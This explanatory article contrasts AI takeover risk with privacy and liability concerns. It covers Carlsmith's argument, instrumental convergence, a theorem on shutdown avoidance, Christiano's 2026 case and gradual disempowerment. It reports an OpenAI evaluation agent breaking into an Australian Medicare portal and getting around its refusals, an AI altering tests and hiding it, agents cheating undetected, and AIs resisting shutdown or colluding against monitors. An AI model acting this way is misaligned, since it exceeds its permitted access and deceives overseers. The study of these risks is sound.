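# Whether AI could take over from humans, and how that risk differs from privacy and liability concerns

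## What a machine takeover means, and what privacy and liability concerns are

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursuing their own goals come to decide what happens in the world, and people can no longer stop them. Some AI researchers think it could happen within a few years. Others think it is unlikely, or that talk of it distracts from harm AI already does. Privacy and liability are older concerns about AI. Privacy is about what others may do with information about a person, and liability is about who has to pay when someone is harmed. An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser or a computer terminal to carry out a task over many steps, often with little human supervision. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to enter, which raised all three concerns together.

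### Takeover and loss of control

Paul Christiano gave one of the plainest definitions of a takeover in a lecture series in November 2026. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

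This definition depends on who holds power. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would still call the outcome a takeover if everyone survived, because people would no longer govern themselves.

Researchers and governments also use a broader term, loss of control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies it to scenarios in which people no longer control advanced AI systems and have "no clear path to regaining control" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). That last condition excludes an agent that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off. It would include a program that copied itself across thousands of servers and resisted every attempt at removal, even if the program never decided anything important. A takeover is the extreme case, in which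 the systems people can no longer control also make the important decisions.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems work against the people overseeing them, for instance by evading monitoring or seizing computing power. In the passive form, the systems don't resist, but people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee the systems making them. For example, a tax office might let software assess returns, then let it handle appeals, and after ten years employ nobody who could do either job. Bengio and colleagues add that people might release highly autonomous agents on purpose, and that AI systems might slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Researchers call this slow route gradual disempowerment when it leaves humanity unable to shape its future.

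*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these definitions because most writers never explain what control is before they discuss losing it. The paper defines control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If malfunctioning software wrecked the food supply, for example, people would have lost control of it, but no machine would be in charge of it. This is a good reason to distinguish "loss of control" from "takeover". But the definition is broad. The paper accepts that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, whereas the dispute over AI is mostly about losses that nobody could reverse.

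### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws on philosophical work about the nature of power to distinguish three accounts of what people would lose if AI systems gained great power.

Domination is illegitimate power over others, where power means the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not do. Such power is often harmless. A basketball coach decides when players train and where they play, but the team has agreed to this and benefits from it. One sign of domination is that whoever holds the power can ignore the interests of those under it. Some philosophers hold that domination requires only the ability, not its use, so a machine able to command people would dominate them even if it never gave an order. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense once they were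 capable enough and controlled armies and economies, so he focuses on the harder question of whether they would use that power.

Incapacitation happens when AI systems undermine a person's ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a life she finds worthwhile.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems take over that role. A human dictatorship would not count, since a human would still be deciding. Extinction would plausibly also mean disenfranchisement, since no humans would be left to make decisions. Disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives would lose control of many decisions.

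These losses can occur separately. People might live in comfort, with food, friends and interesting hobbies, but have no say in where their civilisation was going. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Much of the literature on takeover is about this kind of loss, as is Christiano's definition. Bales himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, so the categories can be useful even to someone who doesn't expect any of them to come true.

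### Why consciousness and malice are not needed

None of the definitions above requires machines to have feelings, though films about robot uprisings usually give them some, most often resentment. The active scenarios do require a goal-driven system, which for Bales means one that selects actions because they promote some goal. A chess program already fits that description within the game because it picks moves that lead towards checkmate, and nobody supposes that it enjoys winning. Developers might build goal-driven systems deliberately because they are useful, or the trait might emerge in training.

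One objection is that a thing can have goals only if it "gives a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales says this should shift our views somewhat but is not decisive, because future systems might be built to care in that way, and a weaker sort of goal-directedness may be enough to create the risk. The weaker sort does seem enough, since losing a contest for resources would harm people whether or not the winner had an inner life.

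A takeover does not require malice either. A company that drains a marsh for farmland harms the frogs without bearing them any ill will. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and those goals may leave no room for human welfare. Passive loss of control does not require even a misaligned goal, because people hand over the decisions themselves. The next section covers whether there is good reason to expect misaligned systems to seize power.

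### A short history of the idea

The worry that machines could take over is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. He suggested that humans were breeding their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well looked after but not in charge. The letter was at least half a joke. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the idea in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He argued that thinking machines, once started, would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

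Later writers worked out how this could happen. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in his 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" that machines may act too fast for people to step in, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, reasoned in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better one, and so on, in what he named an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined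 these ideas into the version of the argument that most researchers still debate.

### What data protection law protects

Privacy has many meanings, but its main legal form is data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to a person who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. Australia's Privacy Act uses a similar test. A list of patients with their diagnoses clearly qualifies. A table showing how many Australians had a knee scan last year normally does not, unless the numbers are so small that a reader could work out who the patients were.

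Organisations that hold personal data owe it to the people concerned to have a legitimate purpose for holding it, to keep it secure, and usually to tell both them and a regulator after a serious breach. In New Zealand, for example, hackers got into Manage My Health, a private website on which patients see their records, in December 2025 and compromised more than 400,000 documents. The Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* reports that the Privacy Commissioner found that the company and the national health agency had too few security controls, and ordered both to comply with the privacy rules by 2027. The agency notified the affected people. The commissioner's later report recommended that the company delete patients' details after three months if they had never activated their accounts.

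### What a liability claim must show

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In common-law countries such as Australia, Britain and the United States, people usually seek payment by suing for negligence, and they have to prove four things.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian and she sues the operator. She must show that the operator owed her a duty to take reasonable care, which is easy because anyone who sends a machine along a pavement owes that duty to the people walking there. She must also show that the operator breached the duty, for example by skipping the brake checks, and that she suffered an injury the law recognises, such as a broken wrist. Finally, she must show that the skipped checks caused the injury, so her claim fails if the robot would have hit her even with perfect brakes.

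Strict liability is the exception because the claimant need not prove carelessness, though she must still prove that the defendant's product or activity caused her harm. Many countries apply it to defective products, and American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Liability claims normally come after the harm, but the prospect of paying can make people more careful beforehand. Much of the case for using liability against AI risks depends on that effect.

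### One breach seen from three sides

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set an agent to research public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the task was part of an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities. Emails that the Australian government tabled in parliament show in some detail what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

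The agent ran without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website where the government publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, obtain a list of files, and write a small test file to the server. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

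OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later.

No one has established that the agent exposed anyone's personal information. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI was judging its own conduct, and by mid-November the government had not published its full review. But the evidence does not rest on OpenAI's word alone. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregate statistics and contained no medical histories or bank details. Infobae's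 *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) also describes the copied material as aggregate health figures and internal files. On this evidence, there was very little for data protection law to cover.

The 2022 attack on the Australian health insurer Medibank severely harmed people's privacy, which the agent's break-in hardly affected. The thieves took 9.7 million records containing names, dates of birth, Medicare numbers and sensitive medical information, and some of these ended up on the dark web, according to the Australian Government's *Cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyber attack*. People can replace a bank card, but the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Medibank cyber incident* (2022) called the potential harm from exposed health information "irreparable".

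Probably no one will have to pay for the break-in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. The first claim needs some caution. The Australian Federal Police said it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is different from finding that no crime occurred. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

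That exchange was about criminal punishment. A claim for damages would have to pass the four tests, which would be difficult. Breach is arguable, since OpenAI ran an agent without the usual safeguards and took almost two months to notice what the agent had done. Causation is fairly clear, although OpenAI could point to the flaw in the portal. The law is much less settled on whether a developer owes a duty of care to every website its agent comes across. Injury is the weakest part of the claim. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted anything, and Albanese himself described the direct implications as minor. That leaves the cost of staff time and repairs, and common-law courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence.

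OpenAI's explanation for why the agent went outside its task, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), is that its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". Albanese said that the agent had found a way around repeated refusals from the site. In this account, the agent broke in to get an answer, which does not require hostility or awareness.

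This was misaligned behaviour, but it was not a loss of control as the Singapore Consensus defines it. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept access to the server, and the company could still change the model or shut it down. The gap in oversight should worry anyone concerned about takeover. For almost two months OpenAI did not know what its own agent had done, and once it knew, it was free not to disclose it. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that telling the victims was at their discretion. OpenAI has since introduced real-time monitoring of models under test, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said this allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, Infobae reports.

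The same event therefore looks trivial to a privacy regulator, like a weak case to a lawyer seeking damages, and serious to someone asking whether developers can keep track of their agents. The table compares the three concerns in general terms.

| Concern | Who suffers the harm | When the harm shows | Whether anyone can undo it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Identifiable people whose information others expose or misuse | Often at the breach or when someone misuses the data, though victims may learn of it late | Partly: people can replace cards and passwords, but cannot make a known diagnosis secret again | The person concerned, the organisation holding the data, and a privacy regulator |
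| Liability | A person or organisation with an injury that the law recognises | Before the claim, which normally follows the harm | Partly: money makes up for many losses, though not for a death | The injured party, through a court or a settlement |
| AI takeover | Everyone, including people not yet born | Possibly only when it is too late to respond | No, or only by regaining control against the systems' resistance | Developers and governments, mainly beforehand |

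## The view that misaligned AI could seize control

People who expect a takeover mostly argue that companies are trying to build AI agents that plan and act better than people do, and that training may give those agents goals nobody intended. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and an agent can't pursue any goal once someone has switched it off. They conclude that a capable agent with the wrong goals would have a reason to work against the people overseeing it, and would succeed if it were capable enough.

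*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to write down each step of the argument separately. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. He had joined Anthropic by the time of his December 2025 talk on AI alignment.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks whether power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true. Each premise in his argument assumes that the earlier ones hold.

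He first asks whether people will be able to build the dangerous kind of system at an affordable price. Such a system would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It would make plans using a model of the world and carry them out. It would also be able to work out how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, for instance if someone tried to turn it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, made plans, but it modeled only the game.

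Carlsmith had to rely on forecasts for this premise in 2021, but there is now more direct evidence. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems now complete about 40% of these jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

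The argument also depends on developers having strong incentives to build such systems. Planning and an understanding of the world are useful in many jobs that people would pay a machine to do, and both might emerge in training even if developers didn't intend them to. The main doubt is whether collections of specialised tools could do the same work. For example, a company can translate documents or classify proteins without a system that understands power. Companies now sell general-purpose agents, which weakens this doubt.

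Much of the dispute is about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith's premise is that a system that never seeks power in unintended ways, in any situation after release, is much harder to build than one that would do so but still looks good enough to release. A dangerous system might look good because it hides its aims, or because it is so profitable that its owner takes the risk. Carlsmith finds the premise plausible because developers search for systems that score well on some measure, without directly choosing or understanding the goals behind the scores. He still gives it less than a 50% chance of being true, partly because training heavily against visible power-seeking might greatly reduce the problem.

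Carlsmith's next condition is that some of these systems actually seek power after release and do over $1 trillion in damage. He expects smaller failures to give warning first, and companies have good reasons to avoid a disaster of that size. But some developers are less careful than others, and once they release risky systems, the rest come under pressure to follow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States races China to build AI more capable than people, both may lower their safety standards to get there first.

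The damage must then grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far short of ending human control, and people might stop the systems before the damage went further. Carlsmith worries because the systems would be working against those efforts, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't adapt to the cleanup.

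Finally, the argument requires that this loss of power be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith is almost sure it would be. He allows that people might one day be right to share power with AI systems, but he wants them to choose that deliberately before AI systems force it on them.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability, if the earlier premises hold | Probability that every premise so far holds |
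|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing just two of the figures can produce an increase that large. If alignment difficulty and disempowerment each went from 40% to 60%, for example, the product would be almost 12%.

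### What the multiplication can hide

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the 5% estimate. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

The conditions attached to such estimates are hard to imagine properly. The 40% estimate for disempowerment should apply to a world in which developers have already released power-seeking systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have probably ignored several warnings, so they may well ignore the next one. Anyone who pictures today's world instead could give too low an estimate.

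The number of steps also matters, because people hesitate to call any claim about the future nearly certain. Someone who gives 80% to every step gets 26% from six steps and 11% from ten, even if the ten are the same six divided more finely. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his argument to three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5% again. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he was used to the longer version by then and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

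A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial reason. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

Some readers thought the whole approach understated the risk. In a review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?", Eli objects that Carlsmith asks what it takes to avoid a catastrophe rather than what it takes to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. But a short argument can also leave steps unstated, and Carlsmith thinks he could be overstating the risk, because most of the people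 he discusses it with already worry about it and he suspects that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong.

The figures are most useful for finding where two people disagree. For example, someone who accepts every premise except that alignment is difficult needs to look at how training works.

### How training can produce unintended goals

Training shapes a modern AI system's goals; developers do not write them line by line. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

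Sometimes the score itself is wrong, because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want and instead reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in that usually goes along with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several examples. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and based the reward on the red block's height, but the system learned to turn the red block on its end.

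An AI can learn the wrong goal even from a correct score if two goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value keys for themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept cutting as fast as it could in new places until it caused deforestation. Both agents did well in training, so their scores didn't reveal either problem.

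More capable systems could make such mistakes harder to detect. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the argument depends on some systems knowing that they are AI systems and being able to tell training from deployment. If such a system behaved well in tests, the results would not show whether it had the goals its developers wanted or had other goals and behaved well to keep the developers from finding out and changing them.

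Thorstad doubts that errors like these would grow into goals that would give an AI reason to disempower humanity, because many of the examples involve very simple systems and language models understand instructions much better. Defenders of the argument reply that a system can understand an instruction without following it. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave an example in an interview with Persuasion. Users had reported that an AI system altered software tests instead of solving the problem. When they complained, it admitted the mistake, then altered the tests again and hid what it had done. User reports are weak evidence, but the example is a fair answer to the idea that better understanding would be enough to prevent such errors.

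### Why very different goals could all lead to power

An unintended goal may be harmless, such as hoarding keys in a video game. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that the danger depends less on the goal than on how well the agent reasons about achieving it. He imagined a robot built only to play chess. If it reasoned well about winning, it would conclude that it could not win games if someone switched it off, and that more computing power would improve its play. Omohundro thought that without special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

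In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. His examples include self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Similarly, a student who can't decide between medicine and sculpture still has good reason to save money and stay healthy.

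Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals, which is a particular problem for developers. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce as much steel as possible, and its developers realise they should have told it to limit pollution. If they correct the goal, the agent will produce less steel. That outcome is bad according to its current goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent the correction.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to discover that it ought to win. He allows that intelligent systems might converge on similar goals for other reasons, such as the benefits of cooperation, but thinks it unwise to count on this when the systems are much more powerful than people.

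Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this shows agents would pursue it far enough to disempower everyone.

### A theorem about shutdown

Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have suggested that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. The researchers then ask which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

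In a toy example, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single end state called Off, or stay on and move to one of three other end states, A, B or C. It remains forever in the state it picks, and only its long-run reward counts. The four states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, for instance uniformly between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require staying on, so an optimal agent stays on in 75% of cases. It does not need to fear death to do this, because it is only choosing the state with the highest reward. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would stay on in 99% of cases.

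Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They calculate it from the best reward an agent could get from its current position, averaged over many reward functions. In the same case, an agent in Off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw between 0 and 1. An agent that has stayed on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The full theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, of which 18 put the highest reward behind staying on and 6 put it on Off. More generally, if one choice leads to a set of end states that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, then however the rewards are first assigned, at least as many of the reorderings will favour the larger set as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game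 Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops in one "game over" state, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

The theorem covers only optimal agents in a world with a finite number of states, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. It also counts every reordering of the rewards equally, though developers don't choose rewards at random and could deliberately give Off a high one. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also had no formal account of when power-seeking agents would disempower others, since an agent can, for example, avoid a ghost without taking power from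 anyone.

Researchers have since narrowed the gap between optimal agents and trained ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argued in 2023 that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has also argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. The theorem is a good answer to the objection that only human-like instincts could make a machine resist shutdown, but whether real systems will resist depends on the goals they learn in training.

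### Christiano's argument in 2026

Carlsmith was writing about systems that did not yet exist, whereas Christiano's argument is about how companies train their agents now. Christiano made it in a written statement in September 2026 and in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but he speaks for himself.

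Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that this could motivate an agent to seek power and cover its tracks, because the surest way to get a high score is to control whatever produces the score and prevent anyone from interfering. He writes that this kind of motive seemed possible in theory for a long time, and that recent incidents suggest it is more than theoretical. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman says developers may not be able to rely on one AI system to police the others. If training has given all of them the same interest in a takeover, the systems doing the policing could join in.

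Penalising AI models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, according to a summary of Christiano's view by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that republished his lectures. This can happen because a penalty only applies to cheating that someone detects. For example, developers might penalise a coding agent for deleting the tests its program fails. The agent could avoid the penalty by fixing the program, or by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. If the people or software scoring the work can't tell the difference, training rewards both equally. The developers would see less cheating in either case, so an apparent success might mean that the problem had become harder to see.

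The other half of the argument is that AI could improve very quickly. AI companies want to automate AI research, which could start the self-reinforcing "intelligence explosion" that Good described. New ideas might become harder to find, and experiments might need more computing power than anyone has, either of which could slow progress. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback could be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expects the result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

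OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano says it could take from several months to several years. His main example of how quickly a field can change is mathematics, where he believes AI made more progress in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could follow, though he calls it messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power. Infobae reports that he now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data behind this estimate. Outsiders can't easily check this. He said three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent weeks looking at private data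 inside Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

Speed matters because developers now correct mistakes by finding them, working out what went wrong and retraining the system, which takes time. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped invent, will probably break down at some point. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he believes better scoring and fixes for known forms of cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is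 that AI systems will solve the problem during the acceleration, but people would have to rely on them for this before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

Developers could stop at that point, but Christiano worries that someone else might then continue their work, because their security is too weak to prevent the theft of a powerful system or the methods for building one. He therefore wants companies to slow down now and improve their security first.

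This version of the case avoids some of the guesswork in Carlsmith's, because people can observe cheating and measure the pace of research. Its weakest step is the inference from cheating to seizing control. A model that cheats on a test may have no goal beyond a good result on that test, and lasting control over people would do little to help it get one. Even on 80,000 Hours' account, the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were not attempting a full takeover. Christiano's argument depends on more capable systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, developing broader goals. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the cheating alone.

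### Yudkowsky and Soares's more pessimistic version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any company or country builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that it would make little difference who built it or how good their intentions were.

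Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people came to enjoy sweetness, then later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection had favoured would have struggled to predict that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to be just as loosely connected to its training. They argue that very few of the goals it might end up with would require living humans, and that it would have uses for the resources people need to survive.

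Engineers normally learn from failure by correcting a system that misbehaves and trying again, but they would get no second attempt with an AI strong enough to take over. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says that solving an unprecedented problem "on the first critical try" is "a large ask". Practice on weaker systems may not help enough, because a system that is too weak to take over has a reason to cooperate that disappears once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky says he has no realistic plan. His least bad suggestion is an international ban on large training runs, with extreme measures to enforce it everywhere.

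In comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares put 85% on dangerous systems becoming possible by 2070, 95% on something like alignment difficulty, and 95% on catastrophe if people then deployed misaligned systems. Together these give about a 77% chance of catastrophe, against Carlsmith's original 5%. The two differed partly over how people would behave. Carlsmith expected a good number of warnings before a major failure and thought people might act on them. Soares expected people to respond so badly that they would fail at alignment even if it weren't especially hard.

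## The view that people could lose control gradually, without a revolt

Carlsmith, Christiano and Yudkowsky all worry about AI systems that work against the people overseeing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control permanently even if no system did this. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote, strike or shop elsewhere, but also because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need singers. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less bargaining power.

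Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But even the worst states relied on people, which limited how long they could ignore basic human needs. An economy and a government that ran without people would not have that limit, and people would have lost control of them passively.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work too.

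Earlier machines took over single tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI systems increasingly do both, so a displaced worker may have no more demanding job to move into. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. An accountant might lose her clients to a colleague who uses AI well, years before software could replace them both. Wages might even rise for a while, as they do in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, where they then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

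Decisions would pass to AI systems along with the work. If a shipping company's managers take a day to approve each new route and a rival's AI system decides in seconds, the rival will win the contracts. The managers may know that they are giving up control and still conclude that they would lose too much business by keeping it.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, describe how companies could stop needing human customers. Automated companies might prefer to trade with one another because they can close deals faster, until they no longer needed people to make things or buy them. People might still live well on income from shares or public payments while most economic activity served AI operations, such as building more data centres. In a worse case, AI-run companies would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to buy food even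 though their country was richer than ever.

### The state, with a worked example

Governments need citizens for money, labour and defence. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to the people they ruled. For instance, a government has a reason to build schools if it wants a skilled workforce, and to grant political rights if it wants a motivated army.

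Governments could lose tax revenue if AI agents replace workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing a worker. When an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less.

In a hypothetical country, employers spend $900 billion a year on staff, and the government collects $300 billion of it in taxes. AI agents then take over two-thirds of the work, so taxes on labour fall to $100 billion. The $600 billion that employers no longer spend on staff becomes profit for AI firms and the companies that use them. If the government collects 10% of that profit, it gets $60 billion, and its total revenue falls from $300 billion to $160 billion.

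The government now needs to tax AI more heavily. Several Americans proposed such taxes in 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on what users pay. Neither would come close to filling this gap. But if the government manages to collect 40% of the $600 billion, it has $340 billion, more than it started with, and can pay a basic income to everyone who has lost a job.

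The budget is healthy, but about 70% of it now comes from AI. A general strike used to threaten all of the government's $300 billion in revenue, and now it threatens less than a third of revenue. A power cut at the data centres would cost far more. If electricity runs short, the finance ministry has a reason to supply the data centres before the suburbs. AI firms may also be able to move their profits abroad, so ministers have to keep them happy. Voters can still object, but many live on payments the government controls.

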